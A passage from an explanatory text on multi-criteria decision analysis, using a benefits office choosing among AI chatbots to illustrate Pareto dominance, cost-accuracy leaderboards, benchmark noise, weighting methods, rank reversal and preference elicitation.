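Four random systems compared on four attributes leave an average of 3.4 survivors, so the office's three are not unusual. With ten attributes, almost no systems can be ruled out. One random system beats another on all ten with a probability of 1 in 1,024. Ten systems make 90 comparisons (each system against each of the other nine), so on average fewer than one system would be removed across ten such lists combined. Ilienko and Jin (2026) proved in *Pareto points in growing dimensions* that for large numbers of random options, dominated ones almost disappear once the number of attributes rises well above 2.9 times the natural logarithm of the number of options. For 100 options, that threshold is about 13 attributes.

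Real attributes are rarely independent. Dominance rules out more systems when attributes rise and fall together, as cost and waiting time do in the office's table, and fewer when they conflict, as wrong answers and referrals do for A, B and C. The office shouldn't drop an attribute just to rule out more systems.

### Leaderboards that plot accuracy against cost

Some leaderboards for AI agents now show two attributes instead of one. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents built on nine models through nine benchmarks, for about $40,000 in total. For each benchmark, they plotted accuracy against cost in dollars and drew the efficient frontier.

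On average, less than a third of the models were on the frontier. The most expensive run was on it in only one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on it in seven. On a web browsing test, one agent cost $171 to run and another $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. A ranking by accuracy alone would have shown none of this. These models are from 2025, so a buyer today would need new figures.

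The frontier depends on prices as well as the models. Kapoor and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.1 on the frontier in one of eight benchmarks when they counted dollars, and in three when they counted tokens, the chunks of text a model processes. The price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release, so a cost plot needs to show the date of its prices.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) describes a leaderboard for agents that play games. A turn costs far more in some games than in others, so a plain average of costs would mostly reflect the most expensive game. The leaderboard instead divides each model's cost in a game by the average cost of all models in that game, then takes the geometric mean of these ratios as the model's cost index. A model that costs twice the average in one of two games and half the average in the other gets an index of 1. This method counts every game equally,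 which is reasonable for a general leaderboard, but a buyer who will use a model mainly for one kind of task should calculate its cost for that kind of task.

Kapoor and colleagues connect agents on their frontier with straight lines because a buyer can randomly split tasks between two agents. The office can check its own systems this way. If it sent two thirds of its questions to A and one third to C, it would get 4% wrong answers, the same as B, but 14% referrals compared with B's 8%. The mixture also costs more and takes longer, so B stays in the comparison. An efficient agent that falls below one of these lines is left off the frontier, and no weighted sum of accuracy and cost would select it. In *Which Model for Which Role?* (2026), this was true of 9 of the 15 efficient configurations on one benchmark.

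Accuracy and cost are not enough for most buyers to compare. Kapoor and colleagues left out speed because they ran so many tests in parallel that their timings would not reflect normal use. They also point out that web benchmarks score an agent zero whether it declines a task or leaks a user's credit card details while attempting it. An agent below the frontier on accuracy and cost could still be the fastest or the safest.

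### False dominance

A system can also look dominated through bad luck in testing. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) reanalysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's records to see how many of its differences were larger than chance could explain. It compared each agent on the frontier with the next more expensive one. In 27 of 35 comparisons across seven benchmarks, the tests could not establish that the more expensive agent was more accurate.

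Small benchmarks can reliably distinguish two agents only when the gap between them is large. When both attempt the same tasks, only the tasks on which one succeeds and the other fails help to separate them. If there are m such tasks and the same agent wins all of them, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance is 2 × (1/2)^m. That is 6.3% for five tasks and 3.1% for six, so at least six are needed to meet the usual 5% threshold. The smallest statistically significant gap in success rate on a benchmark with n tasks is therefore 6/n, or 12.5 percentage points for the 48 coding tasks in the analysis. Usually each agent wins some tasks, so the gap has to be larger. Srinivasan and Menzies estimate that the true gap would have to be 20.7 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

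On those 48 tasks, the leading agent cost $170.78 and another cost $34.16. The leading agent scored 14.6 points higher, but the test could not distinguish that gap from chance. The best estimate of the gap is still 14.6 points, and a buyer may be willing to pay for it. Because the result is uncertain, the buyer should test both agents further before paying five times as much.

Cost figures can also be wrong. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated costs from the agents' token logs. The median published figure matched theirs, but one run published at $489.29 came to $41.76, apparently because the records had counted some stored text twice. An agent whose cost is inflated that much can easily look dominated when it isn't.

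The office ruled out D by treating the error rates in its table as exact. Suppose instead that they came from a test with 500 separate questions for each system, and that the true rates were reversed, at 5% for B and 4% for D. B's measured error rate would still be equal to or lower than D's about one time in four, and the office would then wrongly remove D. Leaving cost and waiting time aside, this mistake would matter only if the office considered a wrong answer worse than about two referrals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, it would need about 6,700 questions per system.

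Testing in rounds can save some of that expense. In a method called successive halving, the tester spends the same amount on each candidate, drops the worse half and repeats. Srinivasan and Menzies replayed this method on the coding records. In 80% of cases, it chose an affordable agent that the tests could not distinguish from the best affordable one, after spending $354 instead of the $5,400 it would cost to test everything. The replay assumed that the tester knew the cost of each task in advance, which testers rarely do. At a larger budget, a quarter of the full cost, the method picked the most accurate affordable agent only 60.5% of the time, though its choice was on average just 1.4 points less accurate.

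When there are only a few systems, the office can be more cautious with little extra work by removing a system only when the gaps are clearly larger than the sampling error and keeping doubtful ones, such as D, for the weighing. If D then scores far below the leader, the doubt no longer matters. If D comes close, the office can use its next few thousand test questions to resolve the doubt.

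## Building a weighted score

Once the office has ruled out D, it has to choose between A, B and C, and each of these beats the other two on something. The usual way to combine their figures is an additive score:

V(x) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(xᵢ) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is a system's level on attribute i, such as 4% wrong answers. The value function vᵢ turns that level into a score, from 0 for the worst level in a stated range to 100 for the best. The swing weight wᵢ is the importance of moving attribute i from the worst level in its range to the best, relative to the same change on the other attributes. The weights add up to 1.

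### Scoring A, B and C

The office first sets a range for each attribute, from the worst to the best level among the three systems. The worst level scores 0, the best scores 100, and levels in between are scored on a straight line. Wrong answers range from 8% to 2%, so B's 4% is four points along a six-point range and scores 66.7. Suppose the managers have already settled on the weights in the table (the next section explains how to ask for them).

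| Attribute | Range, worst to best | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 8% to 2% | 0.47 | 100 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Referrals | 20% to 2% | 0.42 | 0 | 66.7 | 100 |
| Cost | $0.10 to $0.01 | 0.04 | 0 | 66.7 | 100 |
| Waiting time | 40 to 3 seconds | 0.07 | 0 | 81.1 | 100 |
| **Weighted total** | | 1.00 | **47.0** | **67.7** | **53.0** |

B comes first by a wide margin. If the office had kept D, D would have scored 54, well behind B but just ahead of C.

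Dividing each weight by its range gives a trade-off rate. One percentage point of wrong answers is worth 47/6, or 7.8 points of the total, and one percentage point of referrals is worth 42/18, or 2.3. The managers therefore treat a wrong answer as about as bad as 3.4 referrals. That rate is between 1.5 and 6, where B was the best choice on errors and referrals alone.

The straight lines are an assumption too. To check one, the office can ask a manager which error rate is halfway in value between 8% and 2%. An answer of 5% fits the line. If the manager says 4%, B's score on wrong answers drops to 50 and its total to 60, but B still ranks first. A straight line makes sense for wrong answers if each one does about the same harm to a different claimant. The line is harder to defend for waiting time because few people would notice the difference between 3 seconds and 10.

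### When it is right to add

Adding the scores is right only if trade-offs between attributes do not depend on the levels of the others. This condition came up when the office listed its attributes. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, call it mutual preferential independence when it holds for every group of attributes. With three or more attributes, an additive value function exists if and only if it does. Suppose a manager would accept three extra referrals to avoid one wrong answer when claimants wait 3 seconds for a reply. To test the condition, the office can ask whether the manager would accept the same number if claimants waited 40 seconds. The office should ask the same kind of question about other pairs of attributes.

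In Smith and Dyer's paper, written as an argument between the two of them, Smith thought an additive score needed only mutual preferential independence. Dyer replied that this condition guarantees that such a score exists, but that the usual method of scoring each attribute on its own may not find it. That method also requires difference independence, which means that an improvement on one attribute is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. The manager now has to judge whether cutting wrong answers from 8% to 2% is as big an improvement when the system refers 20% of questions as when it refers 2%.

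Their example is a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years, and a term for consumption. These preferences have an additive form, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. But if an analyst asks which quality of life is halfway in value between 0.2 and 1, the person will naturally say 0.6, whereas the halfway point in the additive form is 0.447. An analyst who builds the score from such answers can get the ranking wrong. Suppose consumption is fixed, length runs from 0 to 50 years, and quality and length have equal weights. The score then ranks 2 years in perfect health above 12.5 years at a quality of 0.6, although the person values the longer life 50% more.

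Practitioners often skip these checks. Smith and Dyer cite a study for the US Air Force that scored 43 systems on 134 attributes and described its method only as "standard decision analysis techniques". Some theorists doubt that comparing the sizes of improvements means anything, because no choice directly reveals which improvement a person considers larger. Smith hoped to avoid this difficulty by asking what people would pay for each improvement, but Dyer pointed out that the usual shortcuts for doing that also assume difference independence. In Dyer's experience, people are quite willing to compare improvements when asked.

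All this applies to outcomes that are certain. If the office doesn't know how a system will perform, it is choosing between gambles, and an additive utility function then requires additive independence. Under this condition, a person's preference between two gambles depends only on the chances of each level of each attribute taken separately, and not on which levels occur together. The office can test it with two imaginary coin tosses:

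| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | 2% wrong, 2% referred | 8% wrong, 20% referred |
| Second toss | 2% wrong, 20% referred | 8% wrong, 2% referred |

In both tosses, each error rate and each referral rate has a 50% chance, so a manager with an additive utility function must be indifferent between the tosses. A manager who dreads having the worst error rate and the worst queue at the same time will prefer the second toss, and no choice of weights can represent that preference.

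### When two failures are worse than their sum

Keeney and Raiffa's book gives a multiplicative form for such cases. It requires a weaker condition, mutual utility independence: a person's preferences between gambles on any group of attributes must not depend on the fixed levels of the others. With every utility on a scale from 0 to 1, the form is

1 + KU = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ)

Here kᵢ is the utility of having attribute i at its best level and all the others at their worst. The constant K is set so that U equals 1 when every attribute is at its best level. If the kᵢ add up to 1, K is zero and the form becomes additive. For two attributes, the general form is U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + Kk₁k₂u₁u₂.

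*Multiplicative Utility Functions* gives conditions for this form. A decision-maker can realistically check them because each involves only a trade-off between two attributes or a gamble on one. The paper applied them to a six-attribute decision about developing Mexico City's airport.

Suppose claimants can get help from a chatbot or a phone line, and most can use either. The office gives a utility of 0.8 to a day when only the chatbot works, 0.7 to a day when only the phone line works, and 1 to a day when both work. Then 1 = 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.56K, so K is about −0.89.

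| Chatbot | Phone line | Utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | 1.0 | 0 |
| Works | Down | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Down | Works | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Down | Down | 0 | 1.0 |

The losses from the two single failures add up to 0.5, but the loss from a double failure is 1.0. If each service is down one day in ten, the average daily loss is 0.05 when they never fail on the same day and 0.10 when they always fail together, perhaps because they share a network. An additive score is the same in both cases, so an office relying on it would see no reason to pay for separate networks.

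When the kᵢ add up to less than 1, K is positive and each attribute adds more to the score when the others are good. A correct answer in a language the claimant can't read is worth little, and so is a wrong answer in a language they can read. The first failure therefore lowers the score more than a second one does.

### Keeping the weights while the range changes

Even when adding the scores is legitimate, a common spreadsheet mistake can reverse the result. Suppose a supplier offers a system E that gives 20% wrong answers and is otherwise identical to C. C dominates E, so nobody should buy E, and E's availability is no reason to change how B and C rank. But when an analyst adds a row for E, the spreadsheet stretches the range for wrong answers to run from 20% to 2%, and the analyst leaves the weights unchanged.

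| System | Before E | With E, same weights | With E, adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 | 47 | 73 |
| B | **68** | 78 | **83** |
| C | 53 | **84** | 76 |
| E | – | 53 | 27 |

C now ranks above B. On the longer scale, C's 8% wrong answers score 66.7 instead of 0, while B's 4% rises only from 66.7 to 88.9. The managers gave a weight of 0.47 to an improvement of 6 percentage points, but that weight now covers a range of 18 percentage points. Each wrong answer therefore counts a third as much as before, or about 1.1 referrals instead of 3.4.

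To correct this, the office multiplies the weight on wrong answers by 18/6, raising it to 1.41, and then divides all four weights by their new total of 1.94. The weight on wrong answers becomes 0.73. Every gap between two systems' scores shrinks by the same factor, so the systems return to their original order.

A statement such as "accuracy counts for 47% of the score" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the change in accuracy it refers to. The office could have avoided the problem here by removing dominated systems before setting the ranges. But if E cost $0.009 per question, slightly less than C, it would no longer be dominated, and the same reversal would occur. It is more reliable to fix the ranges in advance, say from 20% to 0% for wrong answers, ask for weights that refer to those ranges, and keep both the same when systems are added or removed.

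### How well people adjust for the range

People don't adjust their weights well on their own when the range of options changes. In the 1970s, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked college students to weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for liquefied natural gas plants. The students were unwilling to change their weights when the set of options changed, apparently because they already had a plausible range in mind. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber found that people did adjust their weights when the range changed, but by less than the theory requires.

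Monat's *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (2009) collected eight such studies. Several reported an index that is 1 when people adjust their weights fully and 0 when they don't adjust them at all. Von Nitzsch and Weber's results averaged 0.34. Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* compared three ways of asking. The index was 0.12 when people rated how important each attribute was, 0.62 when they compared swings from worst to best, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they made explicit trade-offs. The wording of the question matters, although no method reached 1.

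After E arrives, the office should triple the weight on wrong answers relative to the others, and a smaller increase may not be enough. A manager who raises the weight by only 50% will still buy C, because B regains the lead only when the increase reaches about 60%.

Monat gives a similar example with three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer puts 70% of the weight on price. Stretching this $200 range to fill the whole scale makes the cheapest car win with 7.0 points out of 10. The most expensive car gets 3.0, though it is much better on everything else. Even with an index of 0.62, the cheapest car wins by 5.07 to 4.94.

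Monat's solution is to let people choose the ends of each scale from their own experience, such as an excellent price and a terrible one, and then ask how important each attribute is. In a test with 42 students and staff, this method put the best car first for everyone. Swing weights on the narrow ranges did so for 98%, but put the cheapest car above the middle one for 14%. Monat counts those rankings as errors, but some may not be, because a buyer could reasonably prefer a car that cost $100 less and was only slightly worse on fuel economy and style.

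A swing weight for one of these wider scales takes the range into account exactly once, so Monat is mistaken to argue that it would count the range twice. Importance ratings give the right answer only if people imagine the scale's range when they rate an attribute. The experiments do suggest that familiar ranges make the questions easier, but the office can use familiar ranges and still ask about swings.

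Ranges also seem to affect people's choices when nobody calculates a score. *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* describes a laboratory experiment that varied the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products. Price increases that widened the range of prices led people to buy more. The paper estimates that adding a seemingly irrelevant option would lead the average participant to pay around 17% more. This is the same distortion as in the spreadsheet, where a wider range makes each unit count for less. A manager who has just seen E may therefore find C's 8% error rate more acceptable, so the office should not rely on the manager's intuition to catch the mistake.

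### Efficient options that no weights select

Suppose three systems have losses of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0) on two attributes, where lower is better. None dominates another. If the first attribute has weight w and the second 1 − w, the weighted losses are 10(1 − w), 6 and 10w. For the middle system to win, w would have to be both below 0.4 and above 0.6. So it never wins, even though someone might well want a system that is moderately good at both. Trying more weights in smaller steps won't help, as de Weck and Willcox point out in their MIT engineering lectures.

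A weighted sum selects the first point that a straight line touches as it moves across the chart, so it can't select a point in a dent. The office's B isn't in a dent, because it does better than any point on the line between A and C, as the earlier mixture of the two showed.

One reply is that such mixtures can fill a dent. Randomly sending half of all queries to each outer system gives average losses of (5, 5), which is better than (6, 6) on both attributes. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2025) calls this Pareto-random routing. If two efficient models cost c₁ and c₂ per query, with c₁ < c₂, and the budget b lies between them, the router sends a share (c₂ − b)/(c₂ − c₁) of queries to the cheaper model and the rest to the other. With a budget of 3 cents per question, the benefits office would send a third of its questions to C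 and two thirds to B, for 5.3% wrong answers and 6% referrals. *RouterBench* (2024), a benchmark for such routers, uses the same kind of mixture to find the best quality available at each cost.

Jitkrittum and colleagues report that random routing is often hard to beat. A router that chooses a model based on each query can do better in principle. They prove that the best rule for a given budget is to send each query to the model with the lowest expected loss plus λ times its cost, where λ depends on the budget. This is a weighted sum that the router calculates separately for every query.

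Mixing works if only the average matters. In the half-and-half mixture, every query still goes to a system with a loss of 10 on one attribute. If harm grows with the square of the loss, the middle system does 36 + 36 = 72 units of harm, while either outer system or any mixture of the two does 100. The buyer should then prefer the middle system. An additive score can also select it if the score's value functions are curved to match. In some cases the buyer can't mix systems at all, for instance when they can afford only one contract or when one of the two systems is illegal.

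Developers face the same problem when they train a model to maximise a weighted sum of several rewards, such as helpfulness and safety. According to *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), fixed weights provably miss the parts of the frontier that curve inward, so the paper changes the weights during training. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) applies the earlier argument for hard limits to training, where a gain in user satisfaction could otherwise offset a breach of privacy or the law.

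Another option is the Tchebycheff score, which judges each system by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point on any attribute. With an ideal of (0, 0) and equal weights, the three systems' largest shortfalls are 10, 6 and 10, so the middle one wins. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning to allocate resources under different preferences, found that, of the methods it tried, a smoothed version was the most robust on strongly dented frontiers. The ideal point usually isn't known in advance, so the researchers had to estimate it during training.

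### Rank reversal in the analytic hierarchy process

In Thomas Saaty's widely used analytic hierarchy process (AHP), people compare two options at a time and state how many times better one is than the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. The original method turns these ratios into shares that add up to 1 on each attribute, multiplies each share by the attribute's weight and sums the results. As *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) notes, decision analysts have known since 1983 that adding a copy of one option can reverse the order of the others.

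Suppose a manager judges that B is four times as good as C on wrong answers, that C is three times as good as B on referrals, and that the two attributes are equally important. A second supplier then offers an exact copy of B.

| | Wrong answers | Referrals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4/5 | 1/4 | **0.525** |
| C | 1/5 | 3/4 | 0.475 |
| *After the copy arrives* | | | |
| B | 4/9 | 1/5 | 0.322 |
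| Copy of B | 4/9 | 1/5 | 0.322 |
| C | 1/9 | 3/5 | **0.356** |

Adding the copy moves C into first place. The copy adds 4 to the total used to calculate shares on wrong answers, but only 1 to the total for referrals. Each unit of quality on wrong answers therefore counts for less than before, while the weights stay at one half each. System E caused the same problem by widening a range. *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Dyer, 1990) calls the method's rankings arbitrary because the method assumes that people can weight broad criteria independently of what lies below them in the hierarchy. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* proposes linking the weights to how the method scales the scores.

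Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009) point out in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* that AHP also has an "ideal" mode, which divides each score by the best option's score instead of by the total. In the example, B then scores 0.667 and C 0.625, with or without the copy. If the analyst keeps dividing by the best original option's score, options added later can't change the existing order either. The three authors add that all the AHP software they know of offers this mode.

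Saaty and colleagues also argue that adding a copy of one option should sometimes change the ranking. For example, a woman slightly prefers one hat to another until the shop assistant brings out a second copy of her favourite. She may then buy the other hat to avoid meeting someone wearing the same one. They conclude that a method that never lets a copy affect the ranking also rests on an assumption that can be false.

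The hat example is convincing because the woman cares whether her hat is unusual, and a copy makes it less so. That reason doesn't apply to the chatbots, because claimants don't care whether another office uses the same one, and a second supplier of B would, if anything, make B a safer purchase. The office should use the ideal mode or fixed ranges unless it can name something about an option that a copy would change.

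### A multi-criteria ranking of language models

An analyst can avoid choosing ranges by using only the order of the systems on each attribute. *Multi-Criteria Model Comparison for Large Language Models*, a 2025 workshop paper by Harman and Scheuerman, does this for 67 models on HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a leaderboard with results in eight categories, including accuracy, bias, efficiency and toxicity. Under their method, a model wins if it beats each of the others in a majority of the categories. If no model does, the method uses a Borda count, borrowed from elections, in which each model gets points for its rank in every category and the highest total wins.

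The models are now old, but the result still shows how missing data can affect a weighted score. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, came first in accuracy, fairness and robustness but seventh overall, with 385 points. Cohere's Command beta won with 457. Much of the gap arose because Llama 2 had no scores for calibration, efficiency or summarisation, and the method assigned it low or middling points in their place. On the other five categories alone, it would have come second, with 297 points to Command's 304. A buyer who saw only the overall ranking might take seventh place as a measure of the model's quality.

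When Harman and Scheuerman repeated the ranking with only 25 smaller models, some pairs switched order, partly because the penalty for a missing score depends on how many other models lack one. They present this as an advantage because it compares a model with its real competitors. But it is also rank reversal, and a buyer choosing between two models would want to know why a third should affect the result. Arrow's theorem shows that this problem is hard to avoid with any method that uses only rankings.

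Ranks also leave out the sizes of the differences. If the office gives 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third on each of its four attributes, C wins with 10 points, B gets 8 and A gets 6. C's lead on cost counts as much as A's lead on wrong answers, although the managers gave a full swing in cost less than a tenth of the weight.

### The case for equal weights

Because weights are easy to get wrong, one option is to make them all equal. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives the classic argument for this. It compares ways of predicting an outcome from several measurements. The figures below are correlations between the predictions and the actual outcomes.

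| Outcome | Expert or student judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even random weights beat the judges, as long as each weight had the right sign. Equal weights did better still, and in two of the three cases they also beat weights fitted to earlier data by regression. Dawes advises collecting at least 15 or 20 cases per measurement before expecting fitted weights to do better. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells one of Dawes's simplest examples, which subtracts the number of arguments a couple has from the number of times they have sex. The result was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples.

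Dawes explains this by a "flat maximum", meaning that weights near the best ones give almost the same predictions. People improve predictions more by choosing the right measurements than by fine-tuning the weights. The measurements must first be on comparable scales, since adding a test score of 700 to a grade average of 3.5 would leave the grades with almost no effect on the total.

However, two sets of weights give similar results only if the attributes are not negatively correlated. For two standardised attributes X and Y with correlation r, the correlation between the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y is (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r). That is 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated, as Dawes reports, but it falls to 0.50 when r is −0.5 and to zero when r is −0.8. Once the office has removed the dominated systems, the remaining ones are good at different things, so negative correlations are likely. Among A, B and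 C, the correlation between wrong answers and referrals is −0.93. Equal weights on the original ranges give scores of 25 for A, 70 for B and 75 for C, so the office would buy C instead of B.

Dawes was predicting, so he could also check each set of weights against the grades students later earned. Someone choosing between AI systems has no such check, because no later outcome will show how many referrals should count as much as one wrong answer.

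Equal weights can still help people who disagree reach a decision. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker, and civil-liberties and minority groups objected that the proposed one caused worse injuries. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and ballistics experts rated the bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers suggested equal ones. The bullet with the highest score had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to injure, and all sides accepted it.

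Dawes notes that only eight bullets were efficient, so any set of weights would have picked one of them. The experts' ratings for serious injury and risk to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. Weighting the three attributes equally therefore put about two thirds of the weight on avoiding injury, a judgement the police might have disputed if anyone had stated it.

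## Asking people for their trade-offs

The scores for A, B and C were calculated as if the managers' weights were already known. In practice, an office has to ask managers for their weights, and the answers depend partly on how it asks. It can ask them to state the weights as numbers, or it can infer the weights from their choices between described systems.

### Asking for a number

Swing weighting starts with an imaginary system at the worst level of every attribute. The office then asks: "If you could raise one attribute to its best level, which would you pick? Call that improvement 100 points. How many points is each of the others worth?" A manager who gives 100 points to wrong answers, 89 to referrals, 15 to waiting time and 9 to cost arrives at the weights used earlier. The method relies on difference independence (an improvement is worth the same whatever the other levels), and it can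 give the wrong weights when managers ignore the range between an attribute's worst and best levels.

In matching, the manager supplies a missing figure: "One system gives 8% wrong answers and refers 2% of questions. Another gives 4% wrong answers. What referral rate would make them equally good?" An answer of 15% means accepting 13 extra referrals per 100 questions to avoid 4 wrong answers, or 3.25 referrals per wrong answer. One question is enough to get a trade-off rate, although the rate may hold only near those levels. But people may fall back on simple arithmetic. A manager who thinks that half the errors justifies twice the referrals will say 4%, which implies that a wrong answer is only half as bad as a referral.

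The office can also ask people to match a certain outcome with a gamble they find equally good, which helps if it wants a utility function for uncertain outcomes. But people tend to overweight small chances and underweight larger ones, so their answers reflect how they weigh the odds as well as how they value the outcomes. Asking them to compare only gambles with equal chances, such as coin tosses, reduces this problem.

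Even swaps, a method that Keeney and Raiffa developed with John Hammond, uses a series of matches to compare real options. The manager changes one option on paper, making up for each change with another, until one option dominates. To compare B with C, the office might begin: "If C took 10 seconds instead of 3, how far would its referrals have to fall to make up for it?" Answers that fit the managers' weights lead to this:

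| | Wrong answers | Referrals | Cost | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4% | 8% | $0.04 | 10 seconds |
| C | 8% | 2% | $0.01 | 3 seconds |
| C, after matching B's waiting time | 8% | 1.4% | $0.01 | 10 seconds |
| C, after also matching B's cost | 8% | 0.9% | $0.04 | 10 seconds |
| C, after also matching B's wrong answers | 4% | 14.3% | $0.04 | 10 seconds |

According to the manager's answers, the last version of C is exactly as good as the real one, and B dominates it. The manager never had to weight a whole range, and the method still works if the trade-off rate differs from one level to another. But each swap builds on the one before, so mistakes accumulate. A swap can also require a larger change than the attribute allows. C has only 2% referrals to give up, and a manager who cared much more about waiting time would have needed more.

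### Choosing between described systems

Most people find it easier to choose than to name a number. In a choice experiment, the office asks, "Which would you buy, a system with 4% wrong answers and 8% referrals, or one with 8% wrong answers and 2% referrals?" It then repeats the question with other levels. Market researchers call this conjoint analysis, and call the estimated value of each attribute level its part-worth. According to *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026), Green and Rao brought the method into marketing, where people in early studies rated whole products. Louviere and Woodworth later proposed the version based on choices.

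The usual assumption, which *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) sets out for its own choice experiment, is that each option has a utility that the researcher can't see and that people pick the option with the highest. The logit model splits this utility into a part V that depends on the attributes and a random part that covers everything else, including slips. With two attributes,

V = β₁ × (wrong answers) + β₂ × (referrals)

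and, for a particular bell-like distribution of the random part, the chance of choosing B over C is

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_B − V_C))

The analyst looks for the coefficients β₁ and β₂ that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose they are −0.68 per percentage point of wrong answers and −0.20 per point of referrals. B is four points lower than C on wrong answers and six points higher on referrals, so V_B − V_C is 0.68 × 4 − 0.20 × 6, or 1.52. The model predicts that the manager will pick B 82% of the time.

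To get a trade-off rate, the analyst finds changes that together leave V the same. One more point of wrong answers lowers V by 0.68, and 3.4 fewer points of referrals raise it by the same amount. The rate is therefore the ratio of the coefficients, β₁/β₂ = 3.4 referrals per wrong answer.

The coefficients also reflect how consistently someone chooses. A second manager with coefficients of −1.36 and −0.40 has the same trade-off rate as the first but would pick B over C 95% of the time. An analyst comparing the two managers' first coefficients might conclude that the second cares twice as much about wrong answers, but that manager may just have been paying closer attention.

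The method fails when people simplify the task, for instance by always picking the system with fewer wrong answers. The coefficient on referrals then shrinks towards zero and the ratio becomes very large. The logit model also gives implausible predictions when the screen shows near-duplicates. Adding an exact copy of B would cut C's predicted share from 18% to 10%, although someone who prefers C to B has no reason to switch to the copy.

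A ratio can also fall outside the range of the choices people were offered. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reports trade-offs in waiting time. Participants would wait an extra week for 5% more accuracy, and they would accept screening by AI alone if results came 39 days sooner. The current wait was only 14 days, so no clinic could shorten it by 39, but the figure still shows that participants strongly disliked having AI read scans alone.

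### When choosing and matching disagree

Suppose the office asks a manager what referral rate would make a system with 4% wrong answers as good as A, which has 2% wrong answers and 20% referrals. The manager says 12%. B has 4% wrong answers and only 8% referrals, so the manager should prefer B to A. But when the office puts A and B side by side, the same manager picks A.

Psychologists call this a preference reversal. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic reported in 1988 that people give more weight to the attribute they consider most important when they choose than when they match. A likely reason is that "it makes fewer mistakes" is an easy justification for picking A, while matching makes the manager think about how many referrals are at stake.

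The office has no general rule for deciding which answer is right, but it can show the manager both answers and the rates they imply. A manager who still wants A is accepting at least six referrals to avoid one wrong answer, and the office can record that rate instead of the four implied by the match.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

An adaptive method uses each answer to choose the next question. If a manager picks B over both A and C, that manager must consider one wrong answer as bad as somewhere between 1.5 and 6 referrals. The office can then test the middle of that range by asking whether the manager would accept 15 more referrals to avoid 4 wrong answers. A yes narrows the range to between 3.75 and 6, and a no narrows it to between 1.5 and 3.75. After four such questions, the range is less than 0.3 referrals wide.

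This works if the manager applies the same trade-off rate to every question. One mistaken answer can exclude the true rate from the remaining range, and later questions won't restore it. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) gives similar reasons to doubt that adaptive questioning is reliable for moral choices.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to six attributes and tests it with people. Earlier work on organ allocation often asked which of two patients should go first, or whether blood type matters more than distance when ranking a patient. Zilberstein and colleagues object that such questions confuse means with ends. They instead asked people about the results of the whole transplant system, and had a computer find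 an allocation policy that produces them.

Each question showed two sets of results, and respondents could choose either one or answer "too close to call". The table shows one such pair and the average weights implied by respondents' answers.

| Result for the whole system | Range, worst to best | Option A | Option B | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor heart | 5 to 22 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 0.37 |
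| One-year survival of patients without a transplant | 50% to 100% | 53.5% | 67.4% | 0.28 |
| Patients transplanted within a year | 40% to 100% | 77.1% | 75.2% | 0.12 |
| Transplant rate in disadvantaged communities | 20% to 80% | 62.6% | 57.2% | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for patients who are hard to match | 20% to 80% | 26.0% | 26.8% | 0.10 |
| Average miles a heart travels | 1,000 to 0 | 854 | 805 | 0.04 |

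The method assumes a linear utility function, which is an additive score with straight-line value functions. The six unknown weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Dividing each difference in the table by its range shows what choosing B reveals about them:

0.04w₁ + 0.28w₂ − 0.03w₃ − 0.09w₄ + 0.01w₅ + 0.05w₆ ≥ 0

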